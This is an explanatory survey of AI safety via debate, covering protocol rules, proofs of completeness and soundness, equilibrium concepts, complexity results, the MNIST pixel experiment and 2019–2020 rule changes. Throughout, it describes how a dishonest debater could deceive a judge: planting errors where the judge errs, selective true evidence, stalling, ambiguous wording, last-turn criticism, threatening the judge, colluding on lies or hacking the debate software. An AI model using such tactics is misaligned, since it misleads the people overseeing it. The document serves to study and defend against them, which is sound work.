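# Proving that the rules of AI debate exclude whole classes of manipulative strategies

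## What it means for a rule to exclude a strategy

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who is a human or a weaker AI model, and the winner gets the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. It is part of scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

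Ordinary supervision stops working as tasks get harder. A person who can do a task can demonstrate it, and a person who can't may still recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. When a task is too hard for either, the supervisor cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, so a reward based on approval favours answers that look good. In *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson.

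Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out what the judge would miss. In its simplest version the game runs like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

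Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not everything that bears on Alaska and Bali. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot say which opening move is best, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

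All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They also raise the worry that training a system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. If some dishonest way of arguing reliably wins, training will reinforce it.

A debate protocol is the set of rules that fix who may say what and when, what the judge decides, and how the debaters earn their reward. The honest debater defends the correct answer with true claims, while the dishonest debater defends a wrong answer by any means the rules allow. A manipulative strategy is one meant to lead the judge to a wrong verdict or a distorted belief. Protocol designers want rules under which whole families of these strategies provably fail.

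### Forbidding a move, making it lose, making it useless

The most direct way for a rule to exclude a strategy is to forbid the move. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two simulated debaters argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. A debater could choose which pixel to reveal but could not misreport its value.

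A rule can also allow the move but make the debater who uses it lose. In the holiday debate, if Alice answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because by switching she concedes that Bali beat Alaska. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats fragile arguments the same way. In its protocol, a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and loses at once if the opponent shows that errors in too few of them would overturn the conclusion.

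Finally, a rule can keep the move from affecting the verdict. Under Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules, the debate narrows to one disputed sub-claim, then to a smaller one inside it. The verdict depends on who wins the last round, so an eloquent speech about some other part of the argument doesn't affect it.

A rule can ban a move, make it lose, or make it useless, and each kind of rule depends on something different. Software can enforce a ban on false pixels. A rule that makes a move lose works only if an alert opponent or a mechanical check catches the move. A rule that makes a move useless may depend on the judge's self-control. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point that the opponent exposes as misleading. The judge should rule against that debater but may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point.

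A rule that bans one move also leaves similar moves available. In the digit experiment, a dishonest debater who could not lie about pixels could still reveal misleading ones and adapt its lie about the digit as the game went on. The honest debater won 74.4% of these games when the debaters revealed six pixels in total. Also requiring the dishonest debater to name one wrong digit in advance and stick to it raised this to 88.9%, removing more than half of the dishonest wins. The remaining dishonest wins came from revealing true pixels selectively, which neither rule prohibited.

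### What a test can show and what a proof can show

Designers can test a protocol by red-teaming it, which means having people or models try to win dishonestly. Barnes and colleagues did this with debates on tricky physics questions. They looked for dishonest strategies that won, changed the rules to stop them, and ran more debates. They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

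Suppose such a programme runs 100 debates without a single dishonest win. If the debates are independent and the dishonest players in this pool win at a true rate p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%, so the pool's win rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 debates without a dishonest win. The formula for the bound is standard for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for that purpose.

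The bigger limitation is that p describes only this pool of players on these questions, and running more debates doesn't change that. A trick that would fool the judge every time, but that nobody in the pool has thought of, adds nothing to the count of dishonest wins, however long the testing goes on. A trained debater is not a random draw from the pool, because training by reward searches for whatever wins and may well find the trick that the human players missed. Barnes and colleagues concede in a footnote that even if a protocol survived everything they tried against it, becoming confident that it would hold against debaters more skilled than any human "seems like a very hard problem."

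A proof covers every strategy the opponent could use, including those nobody has imagined, provided that certain assumptions hold. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, takes cryptography as its model. The hope is for protocols that have provable guarantees under clearly stated assumptions and still match how the real system behaves.

Tests address the second half of that hope better than proofs do, because a proof has to make assumptions about the judge and the debaters' abilities, while a test uses a real judge and real debaters. If even one dishonest strategy keeps winning in tests, some assumption in the proof has failed. This happened early on with the 2018 proof, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* reports that when Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human judges and debaters, they ran into false arguments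 whose flaw neither side could locate.

### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol must exclude dishonest arguments without also excluding honest ones, so proofs about debate have two parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this requirement precise. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no".

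- Completeness: if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice obtains that verdict with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob holds the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. In both conditions the dishonest side may use unlimited computing time, so "whatever Alice does" includes every strategy, however much computation it requires.

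Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a judge who always says "yes" gives perfect completeness and one who always says "no" gives perfect soundness. Most of the difficulty in designing a protocol is in achieving both at once.

Both conditions also concern only the verdict. A debater can satisfy them and still decide which true claims the judge hears, in what order and with what framing, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

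### Ways for honesty to be the best strategy

Game theory has several definitions of a best strategy, and debate protocols differ in which one they achieve. The invented numbers below show how a strategy can meet one definition and fail another. Each entry is Alice's percent chance of winning, and Bob wins otherwise. Alice can answer honestly or use one of two tricks to defend a wrong answer. Bob can look for trick X, look for trick Y, or run a general check that catches either. An honest Alice wins only 80% of the time because this judge sometimes errs.

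| | Bob looks for X | Bob looks for Y | Bob runs a general check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Alice uses trick X | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Alice uses trick Y | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose first that nobody has invented the general check, so only the first two columns apply. A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is not dominant for Alice here, because if Bob looks for X, trick Y wins 90% of the time and honesty wins only 80%.

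A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If Alice is honest and Bob always looks for X, the pair is not an equilibrium, because Alice would do better by switching to Y. If Bob instead flips a coin to choose between his two checks, each trick wins 50% of the time, while honesty wins 80% of the time against either check. Alice then does best by being honest, and Bob can't gain by changing how he checks, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues originally hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

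In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and plays the best reply. If Alice leads by committing to trick X, Bob looks for X and she wins 10% of the time. Trick Y does no better, so Alice's best commitment is honesty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution concept. It guarantees that every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, but the reply may be different for each strategy, and Bob has to find it.

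With the third column restored, the general check serves Bob at least as well as the other two in every row. It is therefore dominant for him, and he no longer needs to know what Alice is doing. Honesty is still not dominant for Alice, because trick X would beat it if Bob mistakenly looked for trick Y. Honesty would become dominant if better rules raised every entry in the top row to 100, since no trick could then do better.

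Li and colleagues prove a result of roughly this kind. Under their conditions, an honest Alice always wins, and one prescribed procedure lets Bob catch a wrong answer with overwhelming probability after enough repetitions, whatever Alice does. They expect this to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg guarantee would. That seems reasonable, since a Bob who needs a new reply for each new trick has to relearn whenever Alice changes strategy, but the theorem doesn't cover training.

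Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for every question (worst-case) or only on average over the distribution that training questions are drawn from (average-case). If an average-case guarantee limits a debater's wrong answers to 1%, a debater that answers 1,000 questions could still give wrong answers to the ten most important ones and win all ten debates. This matters a lot for ruling out manipulation, because a manipulative debater has strong reason to save its lies for particular questions. The soundness guarantee in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper is average-case, while Li and colleagues' is worst-case.

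### How hard a question a weak judge can settle

Theorists measure a protocol's power by the hardest problems it can settle with a weak judge. They classify these problems using complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Five classes come up in work on debate, and each contains the ones before it.

- P holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. These stand for questions the judge can answer alone.
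- NP holds the problems where a polynomial-time judge can check a "yes" answer with the help of a suitable hint, called a witness. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give the example of a logical formula: finding values that make it true may be very hard, but checking proposed values is easy.
- MA is a version of NP in which the judge may use random choices and sometimes err. If the answer is "yes", some witness convinces the judge with probability above two thirds. If it is "no", every witness has less than a one-third chance.
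- PSPACE holds the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the time needed is exponential. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them.
- NEXP resembles NP, except that the witness may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

Debate moves up this scale by adding turns. If H is the judge's decision and q is the question, a judge who hears only Alice can settle questions of the form "there is a statement x such that H(q, x) is yes", which is the class NP. When Bob may answer, the form becomes "there is an x such that for all replies y, H(q, x, y) is yes". The words "for all replies" exclude strategies because they cover everything Bob could say, manipulative or not, so Alice has a winning statement only if no reply changes the verdict. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and Irving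 and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate with a polynomial number of turns can settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues add a rule that lets a debater question earlier copies of the opponent, which in theory extends this to NEXP.

The claim that "there is a winning statement" is weaker than it sounds, because a winning strategy can exist without a debater being able to find it. Lechner and colleagues stress this point, and add that most of the theory has not addressed how debaters would learn such a strategy. Irving and colleagues likewise offer their complexity results as analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

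### The judge as a black box

In those definitions the judge is an algorithm, but nobody can write down the algorithm by which a person judges. Later proofs therefore use a human-judgement oracle, a box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time and that nobody can look inside. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the oracle with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A computer can search the literature and run the statistics by following instructions. Deciding whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw takes human judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle.

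The debaters may query the oracle too, but their queries stand for predictions, based on their training, of what a person would say. Only the judge's queries take human time, so a good protocol keeps them few and narrow. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large piece of code that narrows with each objection to the question of which version of a software library the production system uses, which a person can look up without reading the code.

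Treating human judgement as a black box rules out some powerful tools. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the method needs a mathematically exact description of the computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. They recover efficient checking by making two provers compete, and no known way of questioning a single system can replace the opponent in a debate.

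The oracle also defines what counts as correct. If people reliably misjudge some kind of question, the "correct answer" that the proof protects includes their mistake, and a debater can steer the dispute towards such questions without violating the guarantee. Irving and colleagues name belief bias as one possible example, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. The 2023 model allows for a noisy oracle, whose answer to the same question can vary from one query to the next. Asking several times averages out that kind of error, but doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

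## The 2018 proof that one disputed step can decide a debate

The first guarantee for debate assumes that the judge is a computer program that never errs. Irving and colleagues offered it to support their central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Intuitively, a liar has to make many statements fit together, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit.

They built a website where people could try this with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two debaters see the photograph and describe it to a judge who can't see it. They may say anything, and each may reveal one pixel, which the software shows truthfully. Suppose Alice honestly says "cat" and marks a small rectangle as the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie gives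 Alice something else to check, until the two disagree about a single pixel and she reveals it.

In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, and Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. This is only anecdotal evidence from a few colleagues. The proof covers every possible liar, but in a much more artificial setting.

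### How the proof works

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and no limit on time. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues prove this in two sentences by citing a textbook theorem that puts any PSPACE question into the alternating "there is" and "for all" form. The reasoning behind that theorem also gives a recipe for the debate:

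1. Take a program that uses m bits of memory, counting everything that determines its next step. The memory has 2^m possible states. A program that returns to an earlier state loops forever, so one that finishes must do so within 2^m steps.
2. Alice claims that the program answers "yes", and writes down the final state of the memory.
3. She also writes down the state at the halfway point. Her claim now has two halves: the start leads to the midpoint, and the midpoint leads to the end.
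4. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice writes down the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and so on.
5. After m rounds only one step of the program is left. The judge runs it and rules for Alice if the result matches what she wrote.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can report the true midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she reports, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. An honest Bob picks a false half every time, so the last step fails the check. An honest Alice therefore always wins (perfect completeness), and a dishonest Alice always loses to an honest Bob (perfect soundness).

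The debate stays short even when the computation is exponentially long, because it takes m rounds and each of Alice's messages is m bits long. Conversely, a computer can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length using only polynomial memory, by trying the possible lines of play one after another. Debates of this kind can therefore settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

### A million steps in 20 rounds

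Suppose a program updates an account balance by applying 1,048,576 (2^20) transactions, one per step. Alice calculates the balance correctly through step 699,999, adds an extra 100 at step 700,000, and continues correctly from there, so the final balance she reports is 100 too high.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | Alice's balance at the midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
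| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | correct | later |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | false | earlier |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | correct | later |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | false | earlier |
| 5 | 655,360 to 720,896 | 688,128 | correct | later |
| ... | | | | |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | correct | later |

By now Alice has committed to a balance of, say, 41,300 after step 699,999 and 41,425 after step 700,000. The judge looks up transaction 700,000, finds a deposit of 25, and rules for Bob.

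Alice could invent each midpoint in response to Bob's last choice instead of sticking to one false history, but this doesn't help her. Bob disputes the later half if her midpoint is correct and the earlier half if it is false. The stretch in dispute therefore always starts from a true balance and ends at a false one, and after 20 rounds it is one step long. This is better than a Stackelberg guarantee because Bob never has to guess what Alice is planning.

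Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so 30 rounds are enough for just over a billion steps.

The same method can settle how many of something there are, and Irving and colleagues use it to count primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, say into four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four are right (2, 3, 5 and 7), so Bob disputes the three. She splits these into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last of these, and Alice has to name the prime. If she names 15, the judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 15 is 3 times 5.

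### Which strategies fail

In the account example, the verdict depends only on two balances and one transaction. Nothing else Alice writes can help her, whether she hides the false step in 500 pages of correct arithmetic, surrounds it with true and well-written explanation to make it look credible, or changes the subject to a part of the calculation that nobody disputes. Putting errors in a hundred places doesn't help her either, because Bob needs to follow only one of them to the end.

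A dishonest Bob also loses when the claim is true. He can object in every round, but each objection leads to another true half, and finally to a step that passes the check.

In competitive debating, as Irving and colleagues point out, debaters lose marks if they don't respond to all of their opponent's arguments, so it helps to make more arguments than the other side has time to answer. Under the 2018 rules, one flaw is enough to decide the debate, so every extra false argument gives Bob another place to attack.

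Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of the debate the judge has to read. For any debate with a polynomial-time judge, they write the judge's procedure as a circuit of simple logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to a final output that goes against her. The judge reads Bob's choice and three more bits, which give that gate's output and its two inputs. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, naming a gate takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total and can't be misled by the text it doesn't read.

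Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 of these one-bit readings, however complex the problem. That seems too low as a general figure. In their theorem, the number of readings is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, and the constant depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the number of gates in the circuit is the cube of the question's length, their formula gives about 63 readings. This is still tiny, and the argument for ignoring the surrounding text is just as strong.

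It matters that the designer chooses the judge in these theorems. The judge in the account example is programmed to ignore everything but the last step, but a person who has read the whole debate may not be able to do that. Irving and colleagues note that a judge who could follow only a few consecutive statements at a time would be enough in theory, but they suspect that people would judge less accurately this way.

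### What the proof assumes

Bob has to know the true state at every midpoint. A million additions are easy, but 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years on a machine that ran a billion billion steps per second. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues listed this assumption among the gaps in their theory.

The proof also depends on the judge being right about the last step, which makes it fragile because Alice decides where to put her error. Suppose the judge would accept a false result at one step in every 100,000. The account example would then have about ten such steps. Alice can calculate honestly until she reaches one of them and insert her error there. Bob, following his procedure correctly, will lead the judge to that step, and the judge will side with Alice. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure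 of how well the protocol works, because a dishonest debater will look for the steps the judge gets wrong.

Irving and colleagues doubt this assumption more openly than any other. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to a single inference about objects the judge has never heard of, but the judge could still check that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. They expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. They also worry that Bob's refutation might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

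The proof needs every intermediate state to be short enough to write down and read. An account balance meets this condition, but the state of a large program or an economy doesn't. If Alice can only summarise such a state, she can choose ambiguous words and later change what she means by them. Irving and colleagues treated short states as a condition of their result and didn't discuss this kind of ambiguity.

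The computation must also be deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next one. If the program instead flipped a coin at every step and added a dollar for heads, Alice could report heads all 1,048,576 times. The total would be absurd, but each flip would be plausible on its own, so Bob would have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues raised this problem and left it open. In theory, the designer can make the coin flips part of the question, so that both debaters have to use the same ones, but the researchers thought that real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game. The proof therefore doesn't exclude a common way to mislead people, which is to choose convenient details that are individually plausible.

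Many real arguments don't have the form of a computation. A judgement about a policy may weigh several lines of evidence, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest letting one debater summarise the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, as in the prime example, but that it isn't clear whether it works in general.

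The debaters' rewards must also be strictly opposed. If Bob also gained from a false verdict, he could dispute a true half whenever Alice offered him one, and the last step would pass the check. For this reason, Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They were less sure that the rewards would stay opposed if the system were very capable, since it might hack the debate software so that both sides win forever.

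Finally, both debaters have to play optimally, which no trained system does. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would also try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They knew of no theory showing that training would converge to optimal play. They could, however, make the debaters about equally strong by using the same model for both. Otherwise, a stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute.

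### Earlier results in complexity theory

The mathematics dates back to 1981, when Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* studied computers that can branch in two ways. An "existential" branch succeeds if at least one continuation succeeds, and a "universal" branch succeeds if every continuation does. They proved that such machines, given polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In their proof, the machine guesses a middle state and then verifies both halves. This is the halving debate with existential branches in place of Alice and universal branches in place of Bob.

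Theorists had also described this as a debate long before 2018. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) presents the 1981 result as two players with unlimited computing power who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter too busy to watch a debate between two candidates. With the right format, the voter can tell with near certainty who won by checking a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is.

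This result counts different things from the logarithmic one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues reached in 2026, so the two can't be compared directly, even though this one looks better. The 1995 voter can read the entire question without adding to the count, while the 2026 count includes every bit of the question that the judge reads. The 1995 result also requires the candidates to write their statements in an error-correcting code, which no human judge could follow.

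In 1997, Feige and Kilian studied a verifier who questions two competing provers, neither of whom sees the other's questions or answers. According to the summary in Kol and Raz's *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of questions, and exactly those in EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, with polynomially many rounds. Kol and Raz suggest using competing provers to check work sent to two cloud computing companies. If at least one company is reliable, the customer can identify the correct answer with high probability, without knowing in advance which company to trust.

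In that work, one prover is honest by assumption, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted systems to become honest because honesty wins.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The pixel-revealing game from the previous section used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels (those in the pen stroke). The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

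The debaters were untrained and chose each move with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries out many continuations and favours those that turn out well. The search ran 10,000 trial continuations per move with full access to the judge, so each debater could compute exactly how the judge would react. In the version where the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them succeeded.

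The honest debater's win rate depended on who moved first:

| Pixels revealed | First to move | Lie can change during the game | Lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | dishonest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | dishonest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Moving second is an advantage because the second player can respond to the opponent's last pixel. When the liar had to choose its false answer in advance, this advantage shrank from 14–17 percentage points to about 3. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy averaged 85.2% across both orders, up from below 50% without debate.

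The debaters searched for winning moves against a known judge, so the experiment tested dishonest play more thoroughly than a few human volunteers could have. Dishonest debaters exploited the judge's weak points. The judge's errors had no obvious pattern when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies were concentrated on two digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think their rules may have caused this. An honest debater's best evidence against an 8 would have been an empty spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed both players to show only nonzero pixels.

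However, the experiment didn't test the theorem, because the debaters couldn't make sub-claims. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a general version of this game, in which debaters can only reveal true features of the world to a judge who reasons perfectly about them. If the answer depends on at most N features and each debater may reveal N, the honest debater can reveal everything relevant, so the true answer wins. If they may reveal fewer, this guarantee disappears, even with a perfect judge and no lies about features.

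Whether an MNIST image has an odd number of nonzero pixels depends on all 784 pixels, so revealing six of them can't answer the question. If Alice can instead state how many nonzero pixels each half of the image contains, and Bob can choose which half to dispute, they can repeat this to narrow the dispute to a single pixel in at most ten rounds. The informal cat-and-dog game allowed this kind of narrowing, but Irving and colleagues left formal experiments with it to future work.

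## Rules written against particular evasions, 2019 to 2020

In the 2018 proof, Bob can always lead the judge to Alice's false step. When Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI held debates between people in 2019, honest debaters often couldn't lead the judge to the error. The dishonest debater changed the subject or pretended not to understand, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. The team spent much of the next year writing rules against moves like these.

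They had originally planned to collect large numbers of verdicts from paid online workers. The plan was to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything, and after reading a single explanation. Barnes and colleagues gave this up when they found that debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The failures were easy to see without statistics, so the team switched to a faster loop:

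1. Run debates within the team.
2. If the honest debater reliably wins, try harder to break the rules, for example with harder questions, outside red-teamers or a bounty.
3. If a dishonest strategy wins, describe exactly why it works.
4. Design a rule that removes the problem without obviously creating a new one.
5. Make the rule practical for human debaters, and start again.

In August 2020, Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, invited outsiders to play the dishonest debater.

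Step 3 makes this more than ordinary red-teaming, because a rule aimed at the reason a trick works may also stop its variants. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes hoped for "slightly more principled arguments" that parts of the rules exclude whole classes of strategies. The team's arguments are informal, and each depends on the judge in some way.

### Evading the question

In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues saw this as an attempt to stall and take control of the conversation.

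Barnes explained to Filan that a more careful judge wouldn't solve the problem. A judge who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to look into when two physicists accuse each other of a mistake. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

Under the 2019 rules, each debater writes an argument of two to four short claims, then lists objections to the other's argument. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of their own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. Changing the subject therefore no longer helps a debater, however they do it.

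The debaters write their arguments at the same time to counter another trick. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were true within that framework. This worked especially well when the honest debater only attacked. If both have to build an argument, the judge also sees the right way to break the problem down.

The team never settled what a judge should infer from a concession. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded, though they were fairly sure this was wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and raises an objection with a 15% chance of success. Challenging it would cut the honest debater's chance of winning from 90% to 85%, because the next round would decide the whole debate. If conceding would leave that chance at 88%, the honest debater should concede, even though the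 objection is probably wrong.

Narrow rounds also made ambiguous wording more useful to a dishonest debater, and the team introduced cross-examination to deal with that.

### True claims that mislead

One of the team's questions was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the surface (ignoring the tiny weight of the air). A dishonest debater could suggest that the level falls by making two true claims, that the cube takes up more space than its meltwater and that part of the cube is under water.

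An honest debater who can only dispute individual claims has nothing to attack here. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion.

The case for this rule is simple and quite strong. If an argument leads to a wrong answer, either one of its claims is false or the claims don't justify the answer, and the honest debater can now attack either fault. But the judge still has to understand the attack. The ice cube example takes two sentences to explain, while explaining a bad inference in quantum physics might take a long chain of further claims, and the dishonest debater can dispute each one.

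### Comparing answers instead of judging truth

Under early versions of the rules, the question was whether claims were true, which gave debaters a lot to quibble about. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so people disagree about whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false.

They changed the task so that the judge picks the better of two answers to a question. Each debater breaks the question into sub-questions and answers them, and the opponent can propose different answers. Asked whether the King of France is bald, a debater can reply that France has no king. The judge doesn't need a theory of truth to see that this is clearly better than "yes" or "no". The change also helps debaters who are unsure, since "probably, but it might be something else" can beat a confident answer if the debater shows that the confidence is unjustified.

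Which answer is better depends on why someone is asking. Filan is an Australian citizen who lives in the United States. If someone asks whether he is Australian because they want to know where he lives, "yes" is true but unhelpful.

However, "better" also allows arguments that have nothing to do with the question. Barnes described a team in American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, that argued roughly that favouring its answer would make policy debate seem more fun, which would be good for students. An AI debater could similarly argue that choosing its answer will lead the judge to act more ethically.

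Filan asked why the rules couldn't just tell judges to pick the answer closer to reality. Barnes replied that a debater could still argue that obeying this instruction would have terrible consequences. She also didn't want to ban ethical arguments, because people will want to use debate for questions about what they should do.

Barnes and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had discussed an extreme case in which a debater threatens the judge with horrible suffering unless the judge chooses its answer. If a debater can persuade the judge to ignore the rules, none of the arguments for those rules apply. The team's experiments and theory had mostly assumed that judges follow their instructions. Barnes suggested keeping statements short, banning some kinds of rhetoric and having monitors watch for anything suspicious. These measures would probably help, but they only stop manipulation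 that someone recognises.

### Paying to choose where the debate goes

If a debater chosen at random picks the subject of each new round, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they are chosen, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can settle. Barnes worried about such stalemates as much as about dishonest wins, because a protocol that keeps producing draws is useless.

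Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. After each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice. An honest debater who needs eight choices to reach an obvious mistake ends up with 84 points. A dishonest debater who makes eight choices inside a correct argument finds no mistake and loses 16 points. The penalty is the same whichever question the dishonest debater keeps repeating, so the rule covers stalling in general.

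It also covers circular arguments. If Alice supports a claim with reasons that eventually lead back to that claim, Bob can offer a different answer and decline to pay. Alice can then either leave the judge with a claim that nobody has established or keep paying without reaching anything the judge can check.

The fee of 2 points per choice limits how deep a debate can go, because an honest debater would have a net loss of points after 50 choices. Fifty choices are plenty if each one halves the part of the argument in dispute, as in the 2018 proof. But the honest debater has to know which half contains the mistake, and human tests later showed that they may not.

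Payments may also help with a newer evasion, in which a critic saves its best criticism for the final turn, when nobody can reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, discusses research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where critics trained by reinforcement learning did this. In the protocol, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides.

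Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, had pointed out a similar weakness. If the debaters know how long a debate will last, they can safely make an indefensible statement at the end. Demski suggested ending debates at a random point, so that a reply is always possible. Christiano thought that when no rounds are left, the judge should accept an argument only if its premises and logic are self-evident.

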